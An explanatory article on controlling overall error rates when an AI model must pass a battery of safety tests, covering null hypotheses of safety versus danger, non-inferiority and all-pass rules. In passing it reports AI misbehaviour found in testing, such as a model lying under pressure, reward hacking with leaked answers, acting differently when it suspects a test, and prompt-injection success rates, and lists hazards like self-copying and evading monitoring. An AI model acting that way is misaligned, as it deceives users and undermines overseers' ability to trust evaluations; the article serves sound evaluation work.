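# Controlling overall error rates when an AI system must pass many safety tests

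## What a battery of safety tests is and how its errors accumulate

Large AI developers test new models for safety before releasing them. Some tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Others check for bad behaviour by the model itself, or for gaps in the protections the developer has built around it. A test battery is the whole set of safety tests on which one release decision depends. A hazard is a dangerous capability or bad behaviour that a test should rule out.

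A test samples a limited number of the model's responses, so its result can be wrong by chance. A developer may accept a 5% chance of error in one test, but across forty such tests, the chance of at least one error can be far larger than 5%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. Drug regulators have published guidance on it.

### What a battery contains

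Developers report many of their tests in a system card, a document released with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, offered with stricter or looser safeguards) is more than 200 pages long. The November card for the successor model has the same main parts, and Mowshowitz (2026) goes through it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Capability tests measure what the model can do. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with a score for each, predicts the scores of further sequences, and designs new ones to score as high as possible. Each model makes eight complete attempts, or trials, each with up to two hours of tool running time. Anthropic treats the capability as notable if the model's average beats the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists, which Mythos 5.1's did. One of the cyber tests uses flaws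 in an old version of the Firefox browser. Each trial starts from one of 50 categories of crash, and the model must write a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, with five trials per category.

Autonomy tests assess, among other things, whether a model could take over AI research. Anthropic's CoBench gives the model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they were at a past moment. In each trial, the model must find the cause of one technical problem. Anthropic expects any model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%.

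Behavioural tests measure what the model tends to do. The simplest kind tests for harmful compliance, and each trial is one harmful request and the model's response to it. Anthropic runs such requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without safety instructions from the surrounding product, 94.67% of the model's responses were harmless. Other tests look for reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. A trial can be one coding task in which the answer has leaked into the model's working environment, and the model fails if it uses the answer without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. In tests of deception where each trial is a conversation in which the model's instructions press it to lie, Mythos 5.1 lied more often than other recent Claude models.

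Safeguard tests measure whether a system's protections hold under attack. A common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a file. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without a protective layer that inspects such material before the model acts on it, and in 2.05% with the layer.

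Results can depend heavily on what counts as one trial. Although 9.26% of attempts succeeded, at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 78%. A developer who worries about a persistent attacker should count scenarios rather than attempts. In the Firefox test, five attempts at the same category of crash probably resemble each other, so the 250 trials carry less information than 250 unrelated ones would.

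Many behavioural tests also need a rule for turning a score into a yes or a no. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit puts a model through simulated scenarios, and each transcript is one trial. The audit of Claude Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company analysed such transcripts for Mythos 5.2. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted on that belief, and Anthropic reported that 43% scored 6 or more. A cutoff of 5 or 7 could have given a different rate from the same transcripts.

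Some of the evidence comes from judgment rather than counts. Experts rate a model's usefulness for weapons work on a five-point scale, and their ratings can differ widely. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable results. It relied mainly on one task, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. The arithmetic below applies only to tests with a known chance of error.

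### One test and its two kinds of error

Suppose a developer draws 100 harmful requests at random from a large pool, sends them to a model and counts the harmful responses. The developer considers the hazard present if the model would respond harmfully to at least 5% of the pool (the threshold rate). The sample can mislead because a model with a true rate of 5% will sometimes give only one harmful response, or none.

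A statistical test starts from an assumption that the data must refute, the null hypothesis. Here it is that the hazard is present, though a test can also start from the assumption that the hazard is absent. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this hard to square with the null hypothesis if that hypothesis is in fact true. In this test, fewer harmful responses are harder to square with danger. For a model exactly at the threshold rate, the probabilities are:

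- no harmful response: 0.95^100 = 0.6%
- exactly one: 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 3.1%
- exactly two: 4,950 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^98 = 8.1%

Observing one harmful response therefore gives a p-value of 3.7% (0.6% plus 3.1%), and observing two gives 11.8%.

Alpha is the highest probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis that the developer will allow. The developer has to fix it before seeing the data. With alpha at 5%, the developer rejects the null hypothesis that the system is dangerous after zero or one harmful responses, and keeps it after two or more.

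An error of the first kind is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. In this test, it is a false clearance, in which the developer declares the hazard absent when it is present. Its probability is at most 3.7%, since a model with a rate above 5% is even less likely than one at exactly 5% to give at most one harmful response. An error of the second kind is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. In this test, that means failing to clear a model whose rate is below the threshold.

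Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false by a stated amount. If the model's true rate is 0.5%, this test clears it 91% of the time. The power falls to 74% at a true rate of 1% and to 40% at 2%, so a model at 2%, well under the threshold, would fail more often than it passed. Such a failure would not prove that the model is dangerous. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that run drug trials, likewise says that a test may fail to reject simply because the sample is too small.

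### From one test to forty

For a stated set of tests, the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one wrong rejection. The calculation is short if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the results of the others. Take m tests, each with a probability alpha of wrongly rejecting its null hypothesis, and suppose that all m null hypotheses are true. One test avoids the error with probability 1 - alpha. All m tests avoid it with probability (1 - alpha)^m. The probability of at least one wrong rejection is what remains:

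1 - (1 - alpha)^m

For 40 independent tests at 5% each, the probability of no errors is 0.95^40, or about 0.13, so the family-wise error rate is about 87%. The 100-request test above has a slightly smaller error probability, 3.7%, because harmful responses come in whole numbers and no cutoff gives exactly 5%. Forty independent tests like it would still produce at least one wrong rejection 78% of the time.

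Tests in a battery are often not independent. Their errors are correlated when they share prompts, transcripts or a grader. For example, if one model scores the tests for both deception and reward hacking, and it overlooks a subtle form of dishonesty, both tests may miss it. In the extreme case, all 40 tests are copies of one another, so either all of them err or none do, and the family-wise error rate stays at 5%, the same as for a single test.

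The family-wise error rate is never more than m times alpha, however the tests relate to each other. When all the null hypotheses are true, m times alpha is the average number of wrong rejections, and the probability of at least one wrong rejection cannot exceed that average. For 40 tests at 5%, the average is two. Forty identical tests reach this average by producing 40 errors in one battery out of 20 and none in the other 19. The family-wise error rate equals the limit only if two errors never occur together, so independence is not quite the worst case, although it comes close when alpha is small. For two independent tests at 5%, the family-wise error rate is 9.75% and the limit is 10%.

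| Number of tests | Independent, alpha 5% | Limit, alpha 5% | Independent, alpha 1% | Limit, alpha 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| 40 | 87% | no limit below 100% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | no limit below 100% | 63% | 100% |

These figures assume that every null hypothesis is true. If only ten of the 40 are true, only those ten tests can wrongly reject, and the family-wise error rate for independent tests at the 5% level falls to 40%. The developer does not know how many are true, so procedures for controlling this rate are usually designed to work no matter which hypotheses are true.

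The false discovery rate, a more lenient measure, is the expected share of rejections that are wrong, counted as zero when a battery produces no rejections. Suppose that 20 of the 40 null hypotheses are true and 20 are false, and that each independent test has an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%. On average the battery yields one wrong rejection and 16 correct ones, so the false discovery rate is about 6%. The family-wise error rate for the same battery is 64%. One wrong rejection in 17 may be acceptable to someone who treats the results as leads to follow up, but not to someone who needs every rejection to be right. When all 40 null hypotheses are true, the two measures are equal because any rejection is wrong.

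### Why drug trials met the problem first

Drug trials usually measure more than one outcome, or endpoint. A heart drug might reduce deaths, strokes or hospital stays, and the company would like to claim success on any of them. The usual accepted chance of falsely finding a benefit on one endpoint is 2.5%. The FDA calculates that the chance of at least one false benefit rises to about 5% with two independent endpoints, 7% with three and 22% with ten. Testing several doses, time points or subgroups of patients has the same effect if a good result on any one of them would count as success. The people who monitor a trial also look at the data before it ends, partly to avoid keeping patients on the worse treatment, and each look adds another chance of mistaking a random fluctuation for a real effect.

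The FDA wants companies to name all their endpoints and analyses in advance. The accumulation formula depends on m, the number of comparisons, which is unknown if the analyst keeps choosing comparisons after seeing the results.

AI developers face the same difficulty in counting. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. Testing each one separately at 5% would give a developer a 99.7% chance of at least one wrong rejection if all the null hypotheses were true and the tests independent. Comparisons between models multiply in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Across many topics, chance alone will move some scores up and others down, though these changes may well be real.

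For a drug regulator, the error to guard against is fairly clear. It is a claim of benefit for a drug that has none. In a safety battery, the meaning of a wrong rejection depends on what the tests assume at the start. If they assume the model is safe, a wrong rejection is a false alarm. The developer declares a hazard that is absent, and a harmless model may wait for weeks. If they assume the model is dangerous, a wrong rejection is a false clearance. The 87% figure is the same in both cases, and a correction that lowers it also makes true findings harder to reach. A developer has to decide which of these errors matters for a release decision before choosing a correction.

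## Deciding what each test must prove

The same data, tested at the same alpha, can lead to opposite release decisions depending on whether the null hypothesis is that the model is safe or that it is dangerous.

### Two release rules

If the model gives four harmful responses in the earlier test of 100 harmful requests, where the threshold rate is 5%, its observed rate is 4%. Another 100 requests would probably give a different figure. Confidence bounds show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. The method for calculating a 95% upper bound gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples, and the method for a 95% lower bound gives a value at or below it in at least 95% of samples. In this example, the lower bound is about 1.4% and the upper bound is about 8.9%.

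A developer who starts from the null hypothesis of safety releases the model unless the test detects harm:

release if lower bound < threshold rate

A developer who starts from the null hypothesis of danger releases it only if the test rules harm out:

release if upper bound < threshold rate

Four harmful responses satisfy the first condition, since 1.4% is below 5%, and fail the second, since 8.9% is not.

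In large samples, the bounds lie about 1.645 standard errors above and below the observed rate. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next, and it grows with fewer trials or erratic grading. A larger standard error lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. So under the first condition, a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to test it less.

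The table gives the chance of release for a dangerous model (true rate 10%) and a safe model (true rate 1%).

| Requests | Dangerous model, release unless harm detected | Dangerous model, release only if harm ruled out | Safe model, release unless harm detected | Safe model, release only if harm ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 0% | over 99% | 0% |
| 100 | 45% | 0.03% | over 99% | 74% |
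| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 20 requests, almost every system passes under the first rule and none passes under the second, because even a result with no failures has a p-value of 36%. With 1,000 requests, the two rules agree. The choice between them matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are for expensive tests.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adopt the second rule in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They evaluate the claim that a capability is absent with a one-sided test against a threshold rate. When they applied this standard to published evaluations, several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability" had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

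### What happens when a model replaces another

Often the question is whether a new model is worse than the one already in use. A non-inferiority test asks whether the new model is worse by less than a stated margin, and its null hypothesis is that the loss is at least that large. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared this test with the more lenient practice of releasing an upgrade unless someone detects harm. They measured the change in average score, where higher is better, so the signs are the reverse of those for a harm rate:

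- no detected harm: estimated change + z × standard error ≥ -margin
- non-inferiority: estimated change - z × standard error ≥ -margin

For an alpha of 5%, z is 1.645. In the first example, the new model's true score is 0.20 lower than the old one's and the margin is 0.05, so the new model is plainly unacceptable. The standard error is 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the model still passes whenever its estimated change is above about -0.21, which happens with probability 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, it passes only if the estimate is at least about +0.11, which happens with probability 0.00083.

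Doubling the standard error to 0.20 raises these probabilities to about 0.81 and 0.008, because noise makes a bad model harder to tell from an acceptable one. As noise increases without limit, the first probability approaches 0.95 and the second approaches 0.05. The non-inferiority rule therefore keeps the probability of a false clearance at or below 0.05, however noisy the data are.

That guarantee makes good models more likely to fail. With the original standard error of 0.10, a new model exactly as good as the old one would pass the no-detected-harm rule 98% of the time but the non-inferiority rule only 13% of the time.

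### How a correction can increase the danger

Zhang and colleagues then simulated upgrades judged on several slices, which are groups of test cases such as languages or tasks. Each slice had 512 trials, and each trial changed the score by +0.2 or -0.2. The margin was 0.02. In the harmful upgrade, one slice had a true average change of -0.022, just beyond the margin, while all the others improved by 0.08. In the safe upgrade, every slice improved by 0.01. The table shows how often each upgrade passed in 20,000 runs.

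| Upgrade | Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Estimate alone within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Harmful | No detected harm, with correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful | Exact non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmful | Exact non-inferiority, with correction | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Safe | Exact non-inferiority | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
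| Safe | Exact non-inferiority, with correction | 96.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha equally among the tests. With 32 slices, alpha for each is 5%/32, or 0.16%, and the z threshold rises from 1.645 to about 2.95. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a rejection is an alarm, so each alarm now requires stronger evidence. This lowers the chance of a false alarm anywhere among the 32 slices, as intended, but it also makes true alarms less likely. In the harmful upgrade, only one slice could give a true alarm, and each extra slice the developer tested made that alarm less likely.

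The figure of 99.7% comes from an extreme case, in which the harm exceeded the margin by only 0.002, too little for any test of this size to detect reliably. If the bad slice had changed by -0.04, twice the permitted loss, the chance of release would be about one in four with a single slice and about three in four with 32, by a normal approximation. Most of the risk with 32 slices still comes from the correction, without which the test would usually have caught the problem.

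European drug regulators have faced the same problem. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, Benda (2017) calls an adjustment for multiplicity "counterproductive" when many tests serve to flag possible risks, and adds that a lack of proof that a risk exists does not prove there is none.

A correction to the non-inferiority rule is cautious because it makes release harder, but it is unnecessary when an upgrade must pass on every slice, as the next section proves. In the simulation, the correction lowered the chance of releasing the harmful upgrade from 2.6%, which already met the 5% target, to 0.05%. It also blocked the safe upgrade in almost every run.

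### A trial that found no significant difference

The difference between failing to detect a hazard and ruling it out also matters in experiments with people, the most expensive kind of safety test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

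The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received safety training but no protocols, and they had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

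Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the sequence. The p-value of 0.759 was far too high to reject the null hypothesis that AI does not help, which in this report's terms is a null hypothesis of safety.

The intervals are more informative than the p-value. The estimated effect of AI was a 1.4 percentage point fall in the completion rate, with a 95% interval from a fall of 9.9 points to a rise of 6.9. As a ratio, the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives good evidence against the large effect its designers had planned for, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, but it does not rule out that AI doubles a beginner's chance of success.

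The low completion rates are the main reason. Hong and colleagues enrolled enough people for 90% power, assuming that far more of them would succeed. Given the internet group's actual rate, they estimated that the study had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completion and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

Other results pointed towards some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). After seeing the results, the team fitted a model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team did not correct the individual tasks for multiplicity because it considered each one to reflect a distinct skill. That choice also suits a search for danger, because a correction would have moved the cell culture result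 further from significance.

Whether this trial shows that the risk is acceptable depends on the largest acceptable increase, which nobody had set. If a developer had set a margin of 10 percentage points beforehand, the upper limit of 6.9 would have passed. It would have failed a margin of 5 points or a rule that AI must not double the completion rate. Even a pass would have applied only to the models and people in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, users' skill and specialised tools are all improving.

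### Setting the threshold before testing

No number of trials can prove that a failure rate is zero. A test with no failures only shows that the rate is probably below some figure, so the developer has to say which figure would be low enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that responds harmfully to one in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 prompts without doing so. A clean run of that length would be useful evidence that the rate is below 1%, but almost no evidence that it is below 0.1%.

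A threshold rate should be based on the harm that failures would cause. Suppose a developer expects 2,000 serious attempts a year to obtain dangerous help of some kind, and judges that more than 20 successes would be intolerable. The threshold rate is then 20/2,000, or 1%. The estimate of 2,000 may be badly wrong, and the attempts in the test may be easier or harder than real ones, but writing the calculation down at least lets other people dispute it. For hazards that would be catastrophic even once, the same calculation gives thresholds too low for any practical test to confirm, so the developer needs other evidence.

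When people can already do the harmful thing without the model, a margin above the existing rate makes more sense than a fixed threshold. In the biology trial, the internet group provides that existing rate. Drug regulators use a similar margin to require a minimum benefit rather than to limit harm. In some vaccine trials, where an effect of at least a minimum size is critical for approval, the FDA allows companies to build the smallest clinically meaningful effect into the null hypothesis, so that a trivial benefit does not count as success even if it is statistically detectable.

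The developer has to fix the threshold before seeing any results. Four harmful responses in 100 gave an upper bound of 8.9%, and a developer who then settled on a threshold of 9% could declare the hazard absent. The 5% error limit would be meaningless, because the developer would have chosen the hypothesis to fit the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend basing margins on what a loss would mean in use, not on the uncertainty of the model the developer hopes to release. Kaur wants developers to register their harm categories, target rates and decision criteria in advance. Choosing one candidate from many on the same test data breaks the guarantee in a similar way, as a later section explains.

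### Who should carry the burden of proof

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has faced this choice and offered regulators a way to reverse the burden of proof. US factories and sewage works need permits to discharge wastewater, and laboratories check it by keeping small organisms such as water fleas or minnows in it and comparing them with a control group. The traditional method's null hypothesis was that the water is not toxic. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) describes two faults in that method. An imprecise test could pass water that did considerable harm, and a very precise test could fail water whose effect was negligible, so permit holders had no incentive to produce better data and careful ones were at a disadvantage.

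The agency's alternative starts from the null hypothesis that the water is toxic, and the permit holder has to refute it. For long-term effects, "toxic" means that organisms in the water do no better than 75% of the control group's average. In simulations, adding replicates made water with a true effect of only 10% fail more often under the old method but less often under the new one, so greater precision helped permit holders with clean water only under the new method.

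EPA also set limits on both kinds of error. Water with a 10% effect should fail no more than 5% of the time. To achieve that with the tests laboratories ordinarily run, the agency let alpha, the chance of passing water at the toxic threshold, vary from 5% to 25% depending on the organism, with 25% for the long-term minnow test. A null hypothesis of danger can therefore be lenient, and a developer who announces one without stating alpha has said little about how strict the test is. EPA (2024) adds in its training course that neither side should choose the statistical method after testing has begun.

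Some of the people affected objected. A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, argues that the method presumes every sample is toxic until someone proves otherwise with high confidence, which increases the risk of false permit violations. That description fairly fits any test whose null hypothesis is danger when data are limited.

AI developers would face the same drawback, which can be large. In the simulation above, a safe upgrade with 32 slices passed only 24% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried a non-inferiority rule on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 percentage points and about 36 test examples per digit. Every candidate failed, including a set that averaged more than 95% accuracy against the old model's 94.8%. Their method, which makes few assumptions about the data, allowed for an error of about 41 points per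 digit, and bringing that below 3 points would have taken roughly 6,700 examples. A less conservative method would need fewer examples but would still face the same general difficulty. Blocking a model denies people its benefits and, if it is safer than the model already in use, leaves the more dangerous one in place.

The argument for accepting this drawback is that the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Falsely clearing a model with a severe hazard could lead to deaths, whereas failing to clear a safe model usually leads to more testing. Kaur turns this comparison into a formula. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. Release is the better choice if the odds that the model is unsafe, after the test, are no more than 1 to L. Suppose a developer considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and thinks before the test that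 the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer then needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. If a harm rate of 1% is unsafe and 0.5% is acceptable, this takes 915 prompts without a harmful response. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

The answer also depends on what the developer believed before the test. If the odds were nine to one in favour of safety, the evidence would need to multiply them by only 11, and about 480 prompts would be enough at the 1% rate. Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof is probably about these prior odds, which a p-value does not include. Because developers have an interest in believing their own models safe, outsiders have reason to prefer a rule that does not rely on the developer's prior, even though it will sometimes block a model that a well-informed developer would rightly have released.

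The null hypothesis of danger suits severe hazards with a measurable rate and a defensible threshold. The null hypothesis of safety suits broad screening, where a developer checks hundreds of behaviours for signs of trouble and follows up the alarms. A screen that raises no alarms does not prove that the system is safe, so it is not enough on its own to justify release.

### Ten hazards as a worked example

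The following sections apply different procedures to one invented battery of tests. A developer tests a model for ten hazards and ranks them by severity before seeing any results. Each test has its own threshold rate, also fixed in advance, and its null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the hazard is absent.

| Severity rank | Hazard | p-value |
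|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with biological weapons | 0.0019 |
| 2 | Help with chemical weapons | 0.0061 |
| 3 | Attacks on critical infrastructure | 0.044 |
| 4 | Copying itself to outside computers | 0.0004 |
| 5 | Sabotage of safety research | 0.021 |
| 6 | Evading monitoring | 0.062 |
| 7 | Writing working exploits | 0.0052 |
| 8 | Deceiving users | 0.0099 |
| 9 | Reward hacking | 0.028 |
| 10 | Obeying hidden instructions | 0.0090 |

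At an alpha of 5% for each test, nine of the ten results reject the null hypothesis of danger. The test for evading monitoring has a p-value of 0.062, so it does not clear the system of that hazard. If the developer had started from a null hypothesis of safety, none of the ten results would have rejected it.

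## When every test must pass

In the example battery, only the test for evading monitoring does not clear the model at an alpha of 5%. Under the all-pass rule, a developer releases a model only if every test rejects its null hypothesis of danger, so this one result blocks the release, however small the p-values on the other nine tests are.

Statisticians call the all-pass rule an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis, that at least one hazard is present, is the union of the ten individual null hypotheses. The alternative, that every hazard is absent, is the intersection of the ten alternatives. Berger (1980) described the test for buyers who inspect goods. That report, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, became a journal paper in 1982. Its example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as tear strength, colourfastness and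 flammability. Some of the measurements are continuous, others are counts, and some are probably correlated, so a realistic statistical model of all nine would be very hard to build. A buyer who tests each standard separately does not need such a model. An AI developer is in much the same position when a set of tests mixes harm rates, average scores and several grades taken from the same transcripts.

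### Why alpha needs no division

Suppose that the developer runs each test at level alpha. The proof has three steps:

1. If the model is dangerous, at least one hazard is present. Choose any hazard that is.
2. Release requires every test to reject, including the test for that hazard, whose null hypothesis is true.
3. That test wrongly rejects with probability at most alpha, so the developer releases the model with probability at most alpha.

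The argument holds for any number of tests, however they depend on each other, because an extra test can only make release less likely. A single all-or-nothing verdict therefore needs no Bonferroni correction. Forty tests at 5% each keep the chance of releasing a dangerous model at or below 5%.

This is consistent with the earlier figure of 87% for forty independent tests, which was the chance of at least one wrong rejection when all forty hazards are present. The all-pass rule would release such a model only if all forty tests erred together, which has a probability of about 10^-52.

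A more awkward case is a model with one hazard exactly at its threshold rate and no other problems. The other 39 tests almost always pass, so the verdict depends on the one test with a 5% chance of error. Berger proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of a false clearance reaches alpha in this case and never exceeds it.

Bonferroni's correction suits decisions where success on any one test is enough, because each added test is then another chance of a false success. When every test must pass, an added test is another chance of failure instead. Statisticians call the first kind a union-intersection test and the second an intersection-union test, which are easy to confuse. Several readers of a statistics blog did, and Berger corrects them in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014).

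The p-value for the whole battery is the largest of the individual p-values, here 0.062. It applies to one model that the developer chose before the tests began. Zhang and colleagues show that a developer who tests several candidate models and will release any that passes must divide alpha by the number of candidates, regardless of the number of tests.

### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

Drug regulators use the all-pass rule when a treatment must succeed on each of several outcomes, which the FDA calls co-primary endpoints. The maker of an acute migraine drug may have to show that more patients are free of pain two hours after a dose, and also that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. A combination vaccine must work against each of its target pathogens. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient to inform interim design* also lists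 Alzheimer's disease, depression and multiple sclerosis as conditions for which regulators want an effect on more than one endpoint.

The FDA sees no inflation of false approvals in trials that must succeed on every endpoint, because such trials can succeed in only one way, but it is concerned about the loss of power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. The agency suggests planning for about 90% power on each endpoint and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two.

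The increase in sample size is small with two endpoints. For a medium-sized effect and an overall power of 80%, *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials* gives 64 participants per group with one endpoint and 83 with two co-primary endpoints. If success on either endpoint were enough, the trial would need 78 per group, because the company would have to divide alpha between the two endpoints.

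Some people have proposed recovering the lost power by raising alpha, for example by testing each endpoint at 6% or 7% when the target is 5%. The FDA rejects this because it considers an effect on each required endpoint critical, and a higher alpha would make the evidence on each one harder to interpret.

The consequences would be worse in a long battery. Suppose a developer plans each test to have 80% power at an alpha of 5%, then raises alpha, without adding trials, until the joint power is back at 80%. Each alpha would have to rise to about 11% with two independent tests and, by the normal approximation, to about 52% with forty. A model with one hazard at its threshold rate and no other problems would then pass the battery of forty about half the time.

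So the agency's reason also applies to AI hazards, probably more strongly. A developer who raises alpha because the battery is long accepts weaker evidence about biological weapons just because the battery also covers reward hacking, even though biological weapons are no less dangerous. But the argument does not show that 5% is the right alpha for every hazard. EPA openly accepts a higher risk for some organisms in its toxicity test, where alpha can be as high as 25%. A higher alpha is defensible for a hazard if the developer would accept it when testing that hazard alone.

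The advice to keep the number of endpoints small is harder to follow. A developer cannot drop a hazard because testing it reduces statistical power, but it may be able to combine some hazards. In migraine trials, the FDA lets a company use a single endpoint that counts a patient as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom have gone. A developer could likewise grade each transcript for deception, reward hacking and obedience to hidden instructions, and count it as a failure if it shows any of them. If the combined failure rate is below the threshold, each separate rate must be too. But three rates of 0.5% can add up to a combined rate of 1.5%, which is harder to keep below the threshold.

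Averaging across different prompts gives no such protection. If ten policy areas have equal numbers of prompts, a harm rate of 10% in one and zero in the others produces an average of only 1%. The FDA similarly worries that a drug can look good on a composite endpoint because of its effect on the least important component.

### What forty tests cost

For independent tests, the joint power is the product of the individual powers. Forty tests with 90% power each have a joint power of 0.90^40, or 1.5%. For a joint power of 80%, each test needs a power of 0.80^(1/40), or 99.4%.

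In the normal approximation, the number of trials a test needs is proportional to (z for alpha + z for power)^2. A single test with 5% alpha and 80% power has z values of 1.645 and 0.842. Raising the power to 99.4% raises the second value to 2.539, so the ratio of trials is

(1.645 + 2.539)^2 / (1.645 + 0.842)^2 = 2.8

If the developer also divides alpha by 40, the first value rises to 3.023 and the ratio becomes 5.0. The table gives the same calculation for other batteries.

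| Independent tests | Joint power at 90% each | Power each needs for 80% jointly | Trials per test, relative to a single test | The same, with alpha also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 81% | 89.4% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 97.8% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 99.4% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.8% | 3.3 | 6.1 |

The number of trials needed per test grows slowly as tests are added, but the increase applies to every test, so a battery of forty takes about 113 times as many trials as a single test at 80% power. Dividing the significance level among the tests, which is unnecessary here, would raise that to about 200 times as many.

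These figures assume that every hazard is equally hard to clear. In practice, the few hazards closest to their thresholds determine most of the joint power. The earlier test, which used 100 requests and a threshold rate of 5%, clears a model with a true rate of 0.5% about 91% of the time. A model with that true rate for all forty hazards would pass every test only 2.3% of the time. If its true rate were 0.1% for every hazard, it would pass all forty 83% of the time, still with 100 requests per test.

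Zhang and colleagues give a sample-size formula for comparing a new model with an old one on K slices. It works for any bounded score and any dependence between slices. To pass every slice with probability at least 1 - beta, it is enough that each has

n ≥ W^2 / (2 × gamma^2) × (√log(1/alpha) + √log(K/beta))^2

trials. The logarithms are natural. W is the width of the range in which a change in score can fall, and gamma is the distance between the true change and the worst permitted one. K appears only beside beta, the allowed chance of wrongly blocking an acceptable model, because alpha needs no division. Halving gamma quadruples the number of trials, which matters far more than doubling the number of slices.

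In the simulated safe upgrade with 32 slices, W was 0.4 and gamma was 0.03, so the formula gives about 1,400 trials per slice for 80% joint power. The upgrade passed 24% of the time with 512 trials and in nearly every run with 2,048. However, those simulations used an exact test that is less cautious than the formula.

The data fell much further short in the handwritten-digits experiment of Zhang and colleagues, where every candidate failed. To pass, a candidate had to show an improvement of about 38 percentage points on every digit, and the old network was already so accurate that even a perfect replacement would have failed. The 6,700 images per digit quoted earlier would only shrink the allowance for error to the size of the margin. By the formula, a network exactly as good as the old one would need about 30,600 images per digit to have an 80% chance of passing all ten digits, but the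 whole collection has only 1,797 images.

Dependence between tests can make a safe system more likely to pass them all. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 32-slice simulation with different amounts of shared random variation. The safe upgrade passed 24% of the time when the slices shared none of their variation, 63% when they shared half and 96% when they shared all of it. The harmful one passed less than 3% of the time in all three cases, within the 5% limit that the proof guarantees. A developer can sometimes get this benefit by using the same scenarios to test for several hazards. Sharing one unreliable grader also makes tests dependent, but the individual tests may then lack the error limits that the proof assumes.

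### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

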